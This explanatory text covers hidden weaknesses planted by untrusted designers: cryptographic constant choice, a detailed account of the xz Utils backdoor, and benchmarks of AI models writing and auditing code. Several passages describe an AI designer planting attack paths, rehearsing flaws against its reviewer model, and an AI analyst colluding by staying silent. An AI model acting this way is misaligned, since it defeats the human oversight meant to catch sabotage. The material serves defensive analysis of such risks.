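A procedure is rigid if its author explains it fully and it leaves very little choice. Rigidity differs from "nothing up my sleeve" because it depends on how many other results the author could have justified, however innocent the chosen constant looks. If a secret weakness affects 1 in 2¹⁷ acceptable curves and the curves are independent, the earlier formula for a designer who can choose among valid designs gives the designer's chance of finding a weak curve.

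| Curves the designer could justify | Chance that at least one is weak |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008% |
| 960 | 0.7% |
| 294,912 | 89% |
| 2²⁰ | 99.97% |

Demanding the fastest curve is the most rigid of the five approaches, but it takes the most effort. A designer has to write fast software for many kinds of processor and let others test it. For Curve25519, 23 programmers contributed implementations that set speed records on hardware ranging from small microcontrollers to graphics processors. The requirement also works only when performance is easy to measure and one design is clearly ahead. Even then, the designer can argue about which security requirements a curve must meet before anyone compares speeds. Bernstein and colleagues knew of no proposal that reduces the choice to a single curve.

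Someone also has to carry out the check. When Bernstein and colleagues ran Brainpool's published procedure, it did not produce most of the published curves. To reproduce those curves, they had to use a slightly different procedure from a later document, and they found no earlier mention of the discrepancy. The discrepancy shows no sign of malice, but it suggests that for years hardly anyone had tested a set of curves whose main selling point was verifiability.

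Rigidity can exclude good choices along with bad ones. If IBM had filled the S-boxes with digits of π, nobody would have suspected a trapdoor, but DES would have been easier to break. A better rule would have been to publish the requirements and take the first set of tables, in some fixed order, that met them. That rule would have kept the protection but forced the designer to reveal the requirements, which IBM and the NSA refused to do. A rigid rule can also produce a weak design if the weakness is common among the designs it tends to select, such as curves with very small coefficients.

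A complete system is much harder to make rigid than a curve. If an AI's update service involves 20 independent decisions, each with two defensible answers, there are 2²⁰ possible designs, as many as in the search for BADA55. If the company makes ten of the decisions itself, 1,024 designs remain. The company gains much less if those ten have no effect on security, so its analysts need some idea of which decisions matter.

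The company should write its selection rule before it sees the AI's proposal, and the AI should not help write it, because an AI that influences the rule can search among rules as easily as among designs. For values that don't need any special property, the company can ask the AI to commit to a procedure for generating them, and then supply a random number as the procedure's input. If the AI doesn't know the number when it commits, it can't search for a favourable result, although it may still get one by chance if favourable results are common.

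## The xz Utils backdoor: a path outside the diagram

A designer can also hide an attack path in files that reviewers rarely open. In February 2024 a contributor using the name Jia Tan did this to xz Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems. The altered version opened a back door (CVE-2024-3094) in the server that handles remote logins, so anyone with a certain private key could run commands on an affected machine without logging in. FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* (2026) reports that Jia Tan's identity is still unknown and that no widespread exploitation has been confirmed.

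### Two years of useful work

Lasse Collin had helped design the xz file format and maintained the project as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), by the programmer Russ Cox, dates Jia Tan's first harmless patch to October 2021. The following spring, other accounts, probably fake, began complaining on the project's mailing list about slow progress. One wrote that nothing would improve until there was a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health issues and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Jia Tan could change the code directly by the end of 2022 and published their first release in March 2023.

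*Wolves in the Repository* (2025) suggests that xz appealed to the attacker because it was a quiet project with a single developer and offered a way into the login server.

Most of Jia Tan's work was sound. Collin later published a review of the changes on the website of Tukaani, the project behind xz, and marked the great majority "OK". Even some changes that prepared the attack had reasonable justifications. In June 2023 an account named Hans Jansen contributed code that used "ifunc", a feature that lets a library choose the fastest version of a function as a program starts. The back door later used ifunc to run its own code during startup.

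Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which searches open-source programs for bugs by feeding them unusual inputs, could not test code that used ifunc. Jia Tan therefore asked Google to switch ifunc off in its tests of xz. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2024) describes how an automatic check labelled the request ready to merge because Jia Tan was a listed contact for xz.

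### From a compression library to the login server

The path had five main steps, each with an ordinary explanation.

| Step | Why it looked ordinary |
|---|---|
| Hide the malicious code in two compressed test files | Compression projects need odd and damaged files for testing, and xz's notes already said that many of them had no source code |
| Put the instructions for extracting it in a build script that is in the release archive but not in the public repository | Release archives usually contain generated build scripts that the repository lacks |
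| Persuade Linux distributions to adopt the new version | Distributions adopt new versions all the time |
| Get xz's library loaded into the login server | Debian, Fedora and others had modified the server to report its status to systemd, which manages a machine's services, and systemd's library depended on xz's |
| Replace the function that checks a login key | Ifunc allows a library to run code as a program starts |

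The build script extracted the code only when someone was building a Debian or Red Hat-style package for one common type of processor. A person who compiled xz by hand from the same archive got a clean library. Freund, who disclosed the attack in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), thought the restriction to package builds was probably meant to hinder investigators.

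No single team was responsible for the whole path. The developers of OpenSSH, the login server, did not use xz. The distributions had linked OpenSSH to systemd, and systemd's developers had linked systemd to xz. A team that followed Shostack's advice and analysed what it was working on would have seen only one or two of the five steps.

### What the analysts' diagrams would have contained

What follows is a reconstruction of what competent analysts might have drawn in 2023, not a record of an actual review.

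A STRIDE diagram of the login server would have shown a remote user, the server as a single process, the stored keys, a log and the flows between them. The analysts would have asked whether a malformed request could take over the server. They would probably have left out xz, because a status message to systemd requires no compression and the server had no need to send xz data. But the library was loaded into the server's memory, where its code had the server's privileges.

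Analysts who also drew the build process would have come closer to finding this path. Their diagram would have shown a flow from xz's release archive to the distribution's build machine. Under tampering, they would probably have noted that the archive carries a maintainer's signature. But Jia Tan, who created the malicious archives, was a maintainer and signed them too, as Collin confirms in Tukaani's *xz backdoor*. As in the rollback attack on the update service, the package was dangerous even though its signature was valid.

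An attack tree might have looked like this:

OR(steal a key, guess a password, exploit a flaw in the server, bribe an administrator, compromised dependency).

The last leaf covers the xz attack, so the tree is in a sense complete, but the leaf specifies no library, build step or trigger, and so gives an analyst nothing in particular to inspect. *Closing the Chain* (2025) sorts the attack, with hindsight, into 35 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Before the attack, analysts would have had to guess which techniques an attacker would combine, and for which library.

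Even so, the generic leaf could have been useful. Suppose the server loads 20 libraries and each has an independent 0.1% chance per year of acquiring a usable back door. The leaf then has a probability of

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02.

A company that took 2% seriously might have allowed logins only from its own network. Outsiders then couldn't have reached the backdoor, even on a machine that had it. This defence works even if nobody at the company knows about the path.

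Before late March 2024, an attack graph would have shown nothing wrong with xz, because nobody had reported a flaw in the new version. To trace what a hostile xz could reach, the program that generates the graph would have needed a list of the libraries each process loads and a rule that a library can do whatever its process can. With both, it could easily have done so, but only if someone had asked it to assume xz was hostile.

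The *k*-zero day metric, which counts the unknown flaws an attacker would need, does better here. A machine that accepts logins from the internet has a *k* of at most 1, which is correct whether the flaw is in the server or in a library. Analysts could still get *k* wrong if a company placed a second remote-access program in front of the server. If both programs loaded xz, the true *k* might still be 1, but analysts who overlooked the shared library would calculate 2. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) cites an analysis in which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz. Jia Tan's code attacked only the login server, but an attacker who controls such a library could target many other programs.

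### Half a second

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, found the back door by accident. He noticed that remote logins were using a lot of processor time on machines running Debian's development version. He had also seen errors from Valgrind, a tool that detects faulty use of memory. A failed login took 0.807 seconds with the new xz and 0.299 seconds without it.

Freund recorded what the processor did with the backdoor active and inactive, then compared the recordings to find where they diverged. The backdoor added the extra half second by searching the server's memory for the functions it needed. At first he thought someone had tampered with Debian's package, but he found the same code in xz's own release archives. He published his findings on 29 March 2024, 34 days after the first malicious release, and added that he was not a security researcher.

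He needed to know how long a login normally took and to keep asking why this one took longer. He could do this without a list of possible attacks, but the attacker had to have made a mistake large enough for him to notice.

Other people had seen symptoms earlier and accepted an innocent explanation. On 4 March, users of Red Hat's distributions began getting Valgrind errors in the function where the back door started. Jia Tan published a supposed fix four days later, then actually fixed the errors the next day by replacing the two malicious test files. Jia Tan wrote in the accompanying note that the old files contained random data and that the new ones used a fixed starting value so that others could reproduce them, which sounded like good engineering practice.

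So reports of odd behaviour went to the person who had caused it. A company with an AI-designed update service could repeat this mistake by asking the AI why updates had become slow. The AI could remove the delay but leave the attack path in place. Someone other than the AI should investigate and find the cause before anyone accepts a fix.

Looking for anomalies mostly catches careless attackers. The xz backdoor already stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools or if someone started the server from an ordinary terminal. If its memory search had taken only a hundredth of a second, Freund might never have investigated. He could also compare it with an older version of xz, but a new design has no earlier version to use as a baseline.

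This kind of detection also works only once the flawed system is running somewhere. When Freund found the malicious versions, they had reached mostly test editions of Linux distributions, so relatively few people had installed them. That is another reason for the gradual release suggested for the update service.

### Removing the link to xz

The simplest way to block the path was to stop systemd's library from depending on xz. A developer proposed this on 29 February 2024 as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The systemd maintainers accepted the change on 5 March, before anyone had found the back door, but it had not yet reached the affected distributions. Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS never had the link because they did not modify the login server.

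Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, speculated that the coming change made the attacker hurry. If so, the hurry may have contributed to the mistakes that exposed the backdoor, but nobody has confirmed this.

With the link gone, Jia Tan would still have controlled xz and could have attacked something else. Package installers and the Linux kernel also use xz, and on 20 March Collin proposed listing Jia Tan as a maintainer of the kernel's xz code. As a more general remedy, Lins and colleagues suggest running such libraries in separate processes with few privileges, as web browsers do with some of their parts. That would have kept xz's code out of the login server's memory. They think the main obstacle is the work this requires of developers.

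### Comparing the release with the repository

In a Debian mailing list discussion after the disclosure, one packager described routinely comparing each release archive with the project's repository, and was surprised that others did not. The comparison would have shown the altered build script along with many legitimate differences. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* calls checking them all by hand "hard and boring work for humans".

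Another participant in the Debian discussion pointed out that the malicious code was already in the repository, inside the test files, and only the instructions for extracting it were missing. One developer argued in Debian's *Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024) that if Debian had built from the repository, the attacker would have put the instructions there as well. The reply was that more people build and test from the repository, so someone might have noticed.

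Building from the xz repository would have moved the attack path to a more exposed place, but it might still have survived there. Jia Tan kept the extraction step out of the repository, presumably because other developers might have read it. But Jia Tan also sabotaged the repository's check for Landlock, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can touch, by adding a single full stop to a build file. The check then failed even on machines that supported Landlock. Collin is recorded as the committer of that change and probably overlooked the full stop.

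### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Comparing builds then exposes a build machine that secretly adds code. As Lins and colleagues point out, this does not help when the source archive is malicious, because every honest builder will produce the same backdoor.

In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) proposes that a distribution build xz twice, once from the release archive and once from the repository, and compare the results. Source differences that had no effect on the finished library would not show up in the comparison, so nobody would have to read through them.

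When Malka ran this comparison on the malicious release on NixOS, the two libraries were identical because the backdoor did not activate there. When he set a variable to imitate a Red Hat-style build, the library from the release archive was 258 kilobytes instead of 210. The comparison therefore works only in an environment that the attacker targets, and an attacker who knows where it runs can keep the backdoor inactive on that machine.

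Adoption has advanced furthest for the basic form of reproducibility. Debian's release team announced in May 2026 that Debian "must ship reproducible packages" (*bits from the release team*). Debian's software now keeps a package out of the "testing" edition if it is new and fails the reproducibility test, or if it used to pass and no longer does. This rule alone would probably have let the malicious xz through, because Malka found xz reproducible in all 17 snapshots of NixOS's package collection that he tested, from 2017 to 2023. But Malka's comparison needs reproducible packages, so Debian's rule makes it practical for many more packages.

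Progress on tracing where the source comes from is harder to establish. In 2024 Lins and colleagues examined about 61 important Debian packages and found that only 10 used the archive generated automatically from the repository. For 9 others, they could not tell exactly where the code came from. Malka's test was still a proposal to NixOS in March 2025.

### More maintainers

When the malicious version came out, the attacker was one of xz's two maintainers. Fake accounts had demanded that the project add maintainers, which is also an obvious lesson to draw from the attack, since Collin needed help.

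*Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026) discusses requiring two of three maintainers to sign each release, but it did not test the idea on a reconstruction of the xz attack. The rule would have stopped Jia Tan from publishing alone. To catch the backdoor, however, the second signer would have had to recreate the archive from the repository instead of signing the one Jia Tan supplied. The signers would also have to be independent, just as separate components in a network need independent authors. An attacker patient enough to run several identities for two years might eventually hold two of the three keys.

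Lins and colleagues suggest verifying people's identities before they become maintainers, and paying maintainers so that they have time for review and are more expensive to bribe. Both would make an attack like Jia Tan's harder, although an attacker can steal an identity or recruit someone with a real one. Tukaani's change log for March 2026 shows Collin still doing routine maintenance himself, including updating the list of people to thank.

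## AI systems as designers and as analysts

AI systems now write code that other people rely on, and they also search code for flaws. These are the two jobs that mattered in the xz attack. Researchers have measured how often models write insecure code and how many planted flaws they find. But in nearly all of these tests, the people who planted the flaws were not trying to outwit the AI that searched for them.

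### How much code AI writes

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have eight times as many lines to read. The company expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it.

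At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it can merge, so Claude is often both the designer and one of the analysts.

### Accidental, trained-in and planted weaknesses

An AI can make a mistake, as any engineer might. Its training can make it more likely to write insecure code in particular situations, whether or not its developers intended this. It can also plant an attack path on purpose.

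CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) bears on accidental and trained-in weaknesses. The security firm gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. With an ordinary prompt, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. The researchers then added details unrelated to the tasks. When they told the model the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2%.

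The researchers tried 121 combinations of such details and collected 250 responses for each. With that many combinations, a few would probably differ this much by chance. The stronger evidence is that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all politically sensitive subjects in China, made the code significantly less secure.

In one test, CrowdStrike asked for code to process payments, and the model wrote a secure version. When the prompt also mentioned a financial institution in Tibet, the model put secret values directly into the code and handled user input insecurely, yet described the code as following "PayPal's best practices". In another test, it built a website for a Uyghur community with a sign-up form, a password database and an administrator's panel, but the site never checked whether visitors had logged in. The site would still have met a specification that listed only its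 pages and features.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that political training may have given the model negative associations with certain names, which affected its code as a side effect. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

Analysts could not recognise such a weakness from one program. Suppose they see a 10% chance that something in their prompt raises the rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 27.2%. After finding a vulnerability, they should raise this only to

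(0.1 × 0.272) / (0.1 × 0.272 + 0.9 × 0.19) ≈ 0.14.

To have a good chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 400 programs written with the suspect prompt and another 400 without it.

CrowdStrike reports no deliberately planted vulnerabilities, but its method would probably have missed them. The study used another language model to rate how vulnerable each response was, and this model was 91% accurate on 85 responses that a person had also rated. If DeepSeek-R1 had hidden an attack path so well that this model missed it, the response would have counted as secure. The study is good evidence of accidental weakness and fairly good evidence of trained-in weakness, but a low vulnerability score can't rule out a planted attack path.

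### AI and threat modeling

An AI analyst could work through STRIDE. Student teams that did so found only about a third of the applicable threats. Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) tested a narrower skill in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*. They gave eight language models short descriptions of six threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which of the six STRIDE categories applied to each. They varied the prompts and settings, for a total of 52 configurations.

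Their score combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The score was F1 multiplied by the share of answers that were usable, because some models returned nothing, made-up categories or contradictory answers. The best configuration, a general-purpose model prompted with four worked examples, scored 0.69. It identified 11 of the 14 correct categories but also listed 7 wrong ones.

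An analyst who ticked every category for every threat would do nearly as well. Of her 36 ticks, 14 would be correct, giving her a precision of 0.39, a recall of 1 and a score of 0.56. Only 8 of the 52 configurations scored higher. One of the smallest models almost followed this strategy, ticking 29 of the 30 boxes for which it gave usable answers, so its answers were nearly worthless despite its perfect recall.

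Larger models generally did better, but extra training on security or telecommunications text did not reliably help. No model ever answered that it was unsure. Pourhanifeh and colleagues conclude that these models should not do threat modeling on their own.

All eight models are very small by 2026 standards, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable ones. The task also left out the hardest part of threat modeling, identifying the threats, because the descriptions already explained each one. A model that sorted all six perfectly might still fail to think of the rollback attack on the update service.

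Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, studied the reverse case, in which people looked for threats to a system that contained AI. The system reads customers' emails and uses language models to help write market reports. They applied three threat modeling methods designed for AI systems and compared the results with a public list of ten risks in applications built on language models. Of the nine risks that applied, two methods covered four each and the third covered three.

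All three methods missed supply-chain vulnerabilities, such as a compromised model from an outside supplier, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more power than is safe. The study covered only the parts of one system that involved language models, so other applications might give different results. But the supply chain is where the danger lies in an untrusted design, and a team could follow any of these methods carefully without asking what a supplier might have put in a component.

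The methods were still useful. Seven of the company's developers read a report of the results, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". These were first impressions, since none of the seven had applied the methods.

### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

AI systems have done better at finding specific flaws in finished code. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a DARPA competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In August 2025, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on 48 scored challenges containing 63 planted flaws. The organisers had made most of these flaws by hand, drawing on past bugs. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The teams combined language models with fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it misbehaves.

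Together, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, according to *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* by ARPA-H, the US health research agency that collaborated on the competition. That is 86% and 68% if 63 flaws were planted, or 77% and 61% if there were 70, as Cybersecurity Dive reports. The counts may differ because Zhang and colleagues leave out five projects that lacked the programs needed for fuzzing.

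These are totals for seven systems. The winning team earned 79.6 points for demonstrating flaws, at no more than two points each, so its system demonstrated at least 40. In the semifinal a year earlier, the competitors together found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The tasks and budgets also changed between the rounds, so better systems do not account for all of the improvement.

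To claim a flaw, a system had to supply an input that made the program crash or otherwise behave abnormally. For most teams, more than 80% of these demonstrations were valid, but for one team the figure was 61.8%. Two teams' patches were less reliable, with 31.7% and 23.3% valid. The rules did little to discourage guessing, since a system that was wrong half the time on a challenge lost only 6% of its points for that challenge.

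Because each claim came with an input, the organisers could check it by running the program. But this restricts the search to flaws that cause visible misbehaviour when the program runs. When a client in the update service replaces version 9 with a correctly signed version 8, nothing crashes and the client does what its design requires. Someone would have to give a system like those in the competition the rule "never install an older version" before it could recognise the rollback attack.

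### Back doors in compiled programs

Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, planted back doors in open-source network programs and gave AI models only the compiled versions, which lack the names and structure that make source code readable. The models could use standard reverse-engineering tools, and in most tests they had to identify the function that contained the back door.

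The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, found the back doors 49% of the time, although the researchers had not tried hard to hide them and thought a skilled person could find them relatively easily. When the programs were clean, models still reported nonexistent problems 28% of the time. One model described in detail how an attacker could run commands through a setting for storage time, but the program never ran that setting as a command.

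In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function but still gave the wrong answer. The researchers had altered dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command placed in a certain field of an incoming message. The model saw the instruction that ran the command, decided it was probably part of a legitimate feature, and moved on without checking where the command came from. Student auditors of the voting program Hack-a-Vote had likewise noticed some changes without working out their effects. The model came up with the innocent explanation itself, but an untrusted designer could put one in the documentation, where an AI analyst would read it before the code.

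Later results in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* show fewer false alarms but little improvement in detection. The table below compares two models from this test with the combined result of DARPA's competition and with Lily, a tool that uses no language model.

| Searcher | What it searched | Planted flaws found | False alarms on clean material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven AI systems together | Source code | 86% | Not measured |
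| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Compiled programs | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, highest effort | Compiled programs | 46% | 0% |
| Lily | Individual code changes | 90% | 0.2% |
| Lily | New releases | 83% | 4.3% |

GPT-5.2-Codex found only 9% of the back doors when Quesma ran it without the highest effort setting. A company that relied on the 46% figure but used a lower effort setting would badly overestimate its protection.

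*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) presents Lily, a tool for catching back doors as they enter open-source projects. Lily fuzzes the new version of a program for ten minutes and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program. It raises an alarm if an input produces a combination of requests that is unusual for the new version and that the old version does not produce for the same input. Requiring both conditions keeps false alarms low. The test covered 445 code changes and 100 releases from 13 projects.

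Lily had the source code and an earlier version to compare it with, so its higher scores do not mean that it would beat the AI models at their task. It also could not review an AI's new design this way, because a new design has no earlier version. Even for a later change to the update service, it would probably miss a rollback path, because a client makes much the same requests to the operating system whether it installs an old package or a new one.

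Given the results for compiled programs, a clean report from an AI analyst is only mildly reassuring. If a company estimates a 10% chance that a program has a back door, and GPT-5.2-Codex at its highest setting finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6%. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reports a back door instead, the chance rises to about 24%, so such a report would be wrong about three times out of four. These figures assume the back doors are no harder to find than the ones in the test.

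### Flaws in real software

AI systems have also found many flaws that nobody planted for a test. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in important software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing, and that patching them quickly enough has become harder than finding them. The systems in DARPA's competition found 18 such flaws. According to CyberScoop, they patched 11 of the 12 in Java programs but none of the six in C programs.

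Human developers had presumably overlooked these flaws, so the best AI analysts can already add a great deal to human review. But the count does not give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many flaws Mythos Preview missed. Most of the flaws it found were also probably accidental rather than planted. The same skill could help an untrusted designer, since an AI that finds thousands of flaws people missed may also learn which kinds they tend to miss.

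Anthropic tested its automated reviewer and found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website if it had reviewed every change. The test covered only bugs that caused an incident and that somebody later traced. Anthropic also describes these bugs as mistakes by its engineers, so the result does not measure how well Claude finds flaws in code that Claude wrote.

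### Testing a flaw on the analyst first

In DARPA's competition and the tests on compiled programs, the people who planted the flaws had no reason to look for ones that a particular model would miss. An untrusted designer does have a reason, and AI analysts make the search easier because the designer may be able to run the same model that the company uses, whereas it can't practise on a copy of the company's security team. It can then write a flawed design, have the model review it, and try again if the model finds the flaw.

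If the model finds 49% of the designer's flaws, a designer rehearsing against the model should need about two attempts on average to find a flaw that the model misses. At a detection rate of 99%, the designer would still need only about 100 attempts, which might take an AI little effort. The detection rate from a benchmark therefore doesn't show how likely the model is to find a flaw that it already missed in rehearsal.

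How much the designer gains depends on why the model misses flaws. If the misses are largely random, running the review again may catch a flaw that the first review missed. With a 49% chance of success each time, five independent reviews would find the flaw with probability 1 − 0.51⁵, or about 97%. If the model misses the same flaws every time, extra reviews won't find them. Extra reviews also produce more false alarms. At a rate of 17% per review, five independent reviews would raise at least one false alarm on about 61% of clean programs.

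A company can make it harder to rehearse against its AI analyst by keeping its choice of model and instructions secret. Grabowski and colleagues expect attackers to adapt their programs to get past public models, and see this as a reason to use private ones. Secrecy helps less if the designer is a copy of the analyst, because the copy may be able to guess what the analyst would notice.

### Choosing an AI analyst

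An AI analyst may also fail to report a path that it has found, because it shares the designer's aim. Suppose the designer has planted a path. Let *d* be the chance that an analyst who tries to find the path succeeds, and let *h* be the chance that the analyst shares the designer's aim and says nothing. The chance that the analyst reports the path is then

(1 − *h*)*d*.

The table compares a weaker analyst that the company has good reason to trust, an equally capable one from a different developer, and a copy of the designer. The values of *h* and *d* are invented for illustration. The last column shows the probability that a planted path exists after the analyst reports nothing, starting from 10% and assuming no false alarms.

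| Analyst | *h* | *d* | Chance of reporting the path | Chance of a path after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker but trusted | 0 | 0.2 | 20% | 8% |
| Equal, from another developer | 0.1 | 0.5 | 45% | 6% |
| Copy of the designer | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 10% |

With these figures, the equal analyst is the better choice unless *h* is above 0.6. A company can also use both the weaker and the equal analyst. If they work independently, at least one of them reports the path with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.55, or 56%.

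The copy is useless in this example because the designer's aim is assumed in the table to come from training, which the copy shares. If the designer had instead planted the path because it read a poisoned web page, a copy that had not read the page would not have that aim. That copy might be an excellent analyst, since it knows as much as the designer. The company would have to keep the page, and any notes the designer made after reading it, away from the copy.

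A copy of the designer, used as the analyst, is also likely to share its honest blind spots. If a model doesn't realise that a repair routine should keep the stored version number, the same model may miss the error when it reviews the design in a second conversation. Trained-in weaknesses could carry over too. CrowdStrike did not test whether DeepSeek-R1 also reviews code less carefully when a prompt mentions Tibet, but a company could guard against this by not telling the analyst who the code is for.

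An analyst model from a different developer is less likely to share the designer's aims or blind spots, but the two models may have learned from much of the same text. A company can measure how much their blind spots overlap by testing both models on the same set of planted flaws. If each model misses 51% of the flaws and their misses are independent, about 26% of the flaws should be missed by both. If both miss the same 45%, the second model adds little. Quesma publishes a chart of which models solved which tasks, and a company could use similar data to choose a pair whose misses differ. This would not reveal shared aims, which a hostile analyst could hide during the test.

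The company can have better grounds for trusting a weaker analyst. Lily is an extreme case, since it has no aims and engineers can read its rules. But a designer can read those rules too. Kokkonis and colleagues examined five ways to evade the tool and found that evasion takes considerable effort and may not succeed, although a more capable designer might find it easier. The value of *d* for a weaker analyst therefore depends on how much more capable the designer is, and none of the tests in this section measured that.

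A company can rely less on trust by asking for evidence it can check, as the organisers of DARPA's competition did. If an AI analyst claims that an attacker can make a client install version 8, it can supply the exact steps, and an engineer can try them on a test machine. This works even if the analyst is hostile. However, the company should have someone else write the repair, because an analyst that changes the design becomes one of its designers. If the analyst reports that the design has no attack path, the engineer has no steps to test, so the report's value still depends on the analyst's ability and honesty.

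## What the cases share, and whether weaker analysts can anticipate a stronger designer

The best evidence on whether analysts can cope with a stronger designer comes from cases in which someone planted a flaw or left a choice unexplained. The designers usually knew something the reviewers did not, but few were clearly more capable. The entries in the table below on whether a standard method would have listed each path are judgments made with hindsight.

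| Case | What the reviewers knew | Who knew more | Where the path lay | Would a standard method have listed it? | How it came to light, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pvote | 100 lines contained at least one bug | The authors, who were about as skilled as the reviewers | Details of the code | No, a design diagram omits such details | Reviewers found some bugs in a short review and missed others |
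| Hack-a-Vote | Other students had altered the program | Neither side, apart from the hack itself | Code changes, some with effects elsewhere | Only the aim, such as changing votes | A pair of students found about 82% within a week |
| AI Cyber Challenge | There were flaws to find | Neither side clearly | Many familiar kinds of bug | Often | Seven AI systems together found 86% in about six days |
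| Compiled programs | There might be a back door | The researchers who planted it | One function of the program | Only as "back door" | The best AI model found 49% |
| Dual EC | The NSA had generated the points in a classified way | The NSA | Constants | Only if someone asked who chose the constants | Outside experts saw it within about two years, and NIST dropped the generator ten years later |
| Juniper firewalls | Nothing | An unknown attacker | Constants, exposed by a combination of ordinary changes | No | The company found the altered constant after about three years |
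| DES | The tables, but not the reasons for them | IBM and the NSA | Constants, with no known attack path | There was nothing to list | Researchers rediscovered the reason after about 15 years |
| xz Utils | Nothing | The attacker | Outside the diagram | Only as "compromised dependency" | A slow login led to it after 34 days |

Reviewers did best when they knew there was something to find. The Rice students and the AI systems in DARPA's competition found more than four fifths of the planted flaws, whereas the xz back door was found because one engineer noticed a delay. But the tests also differed from the incidents in other ways. The students searched a short program they already knew, and DARPA's organisers drew on past bugs. A warning alone may not help much, since the Pvote reviewers had the most precise warning and still missed bugs.

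The incidents also make detection look easier than it is, because the table can't include planted paths that nobody has found. The 34 days for xz is how long it took to catch one attack, not an average over all such attacks. Analysts can count the misses only in a test where the people who planted the flaws kept a list.

Every known path led to a kind of harm already listed in STRIDE. The analysts missed particular steps, such as a test file that contained code or two routines that shared a loop counter.

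The two NSA cases suggest that reviewers' chances of spotting a planted path depend heavily on whether it uses a fact they don't know. Outside researchers could not explain the DES tables until they had reinvented differential cryptanalysis. They recognized the trick in Dual EC much sooner because it needs only mathematics they already knew. The comparison is rough, since far more people studied cryptography in 2003 than in 1976.

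### Whether people can check plans they could not have made

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects much more capable AI systems to use such facts routinely. He argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that people can't foresee everything a powerful AI might do because it searches options they don't consider, and that its output then acts on the real world, which nobody fully understands. He adds that if its plan achieves something people couldn't have achieved themselves, it uses facts they don't know, so they can't work out all the results. He concludes that an AI whose actions people can fully understand in advance "is much weaker than humans in that domain".

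Yudkowsky is writing about plans ambitious enough to protect the world from later dangerous AI. He allows that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at a very simple game. An update service is somewhere between those two cases. A company's own engineers could build one, so a good design need not depend on anything they don't know. This weakens the third step. But a planted path in the same design could still depend on something the engineers don't know, and the analysts would see only the familiar parts working as expected.

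DES best supports Yudkowsky, although the secret there was used to strengthen the cipher. Dual EC counts against him, because outsiders understood the trick even though the people responsible for NIST's standard did not. The xz backdoor also counts against him, up to a point, because Andres Freund did not have to understand the attacker's plan to notice that logins had become slow. But nothing suggests that Jia Tan was far more capable than the people who read the code, and a more capable attacker might have avoided the delay.

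Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepts much of this pessimism in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He expects AI systems to become "wildly superhuman" eventually, and thinks people would have little chance of controlling extremely powerful systems that did not share their aims. But he calls the claim that people couldn't check an AI's contributions to research "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field of research and development. He offers this as practical experience, and states most of his disagreements without argument.

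The two men therefore disagree mostly about the period when AI is useful but not yet overwhelmingly superior. A company that asks an AI for an update service today is in that period, so Christiano's claim matters more to it than their shared expectations about the distant future.

Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives everyday examples of the same claim. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, but anyone can check a solution. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but checking whether the site works takes little time. The second example also shows the claim's limit, since DeepSeek-R1's website for a Uyghur community had no login check but would have passed a quick test of its pages. Wei's claim helps with an untrusted design only if people can see the property that matters when they try the product.

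AI could also help with the checking. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, concedes in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that people would struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a model, because it might contain many subtle bugs. But if a second model points out a possible bug, a person can judge whether it is real far more easily than they could have found it.

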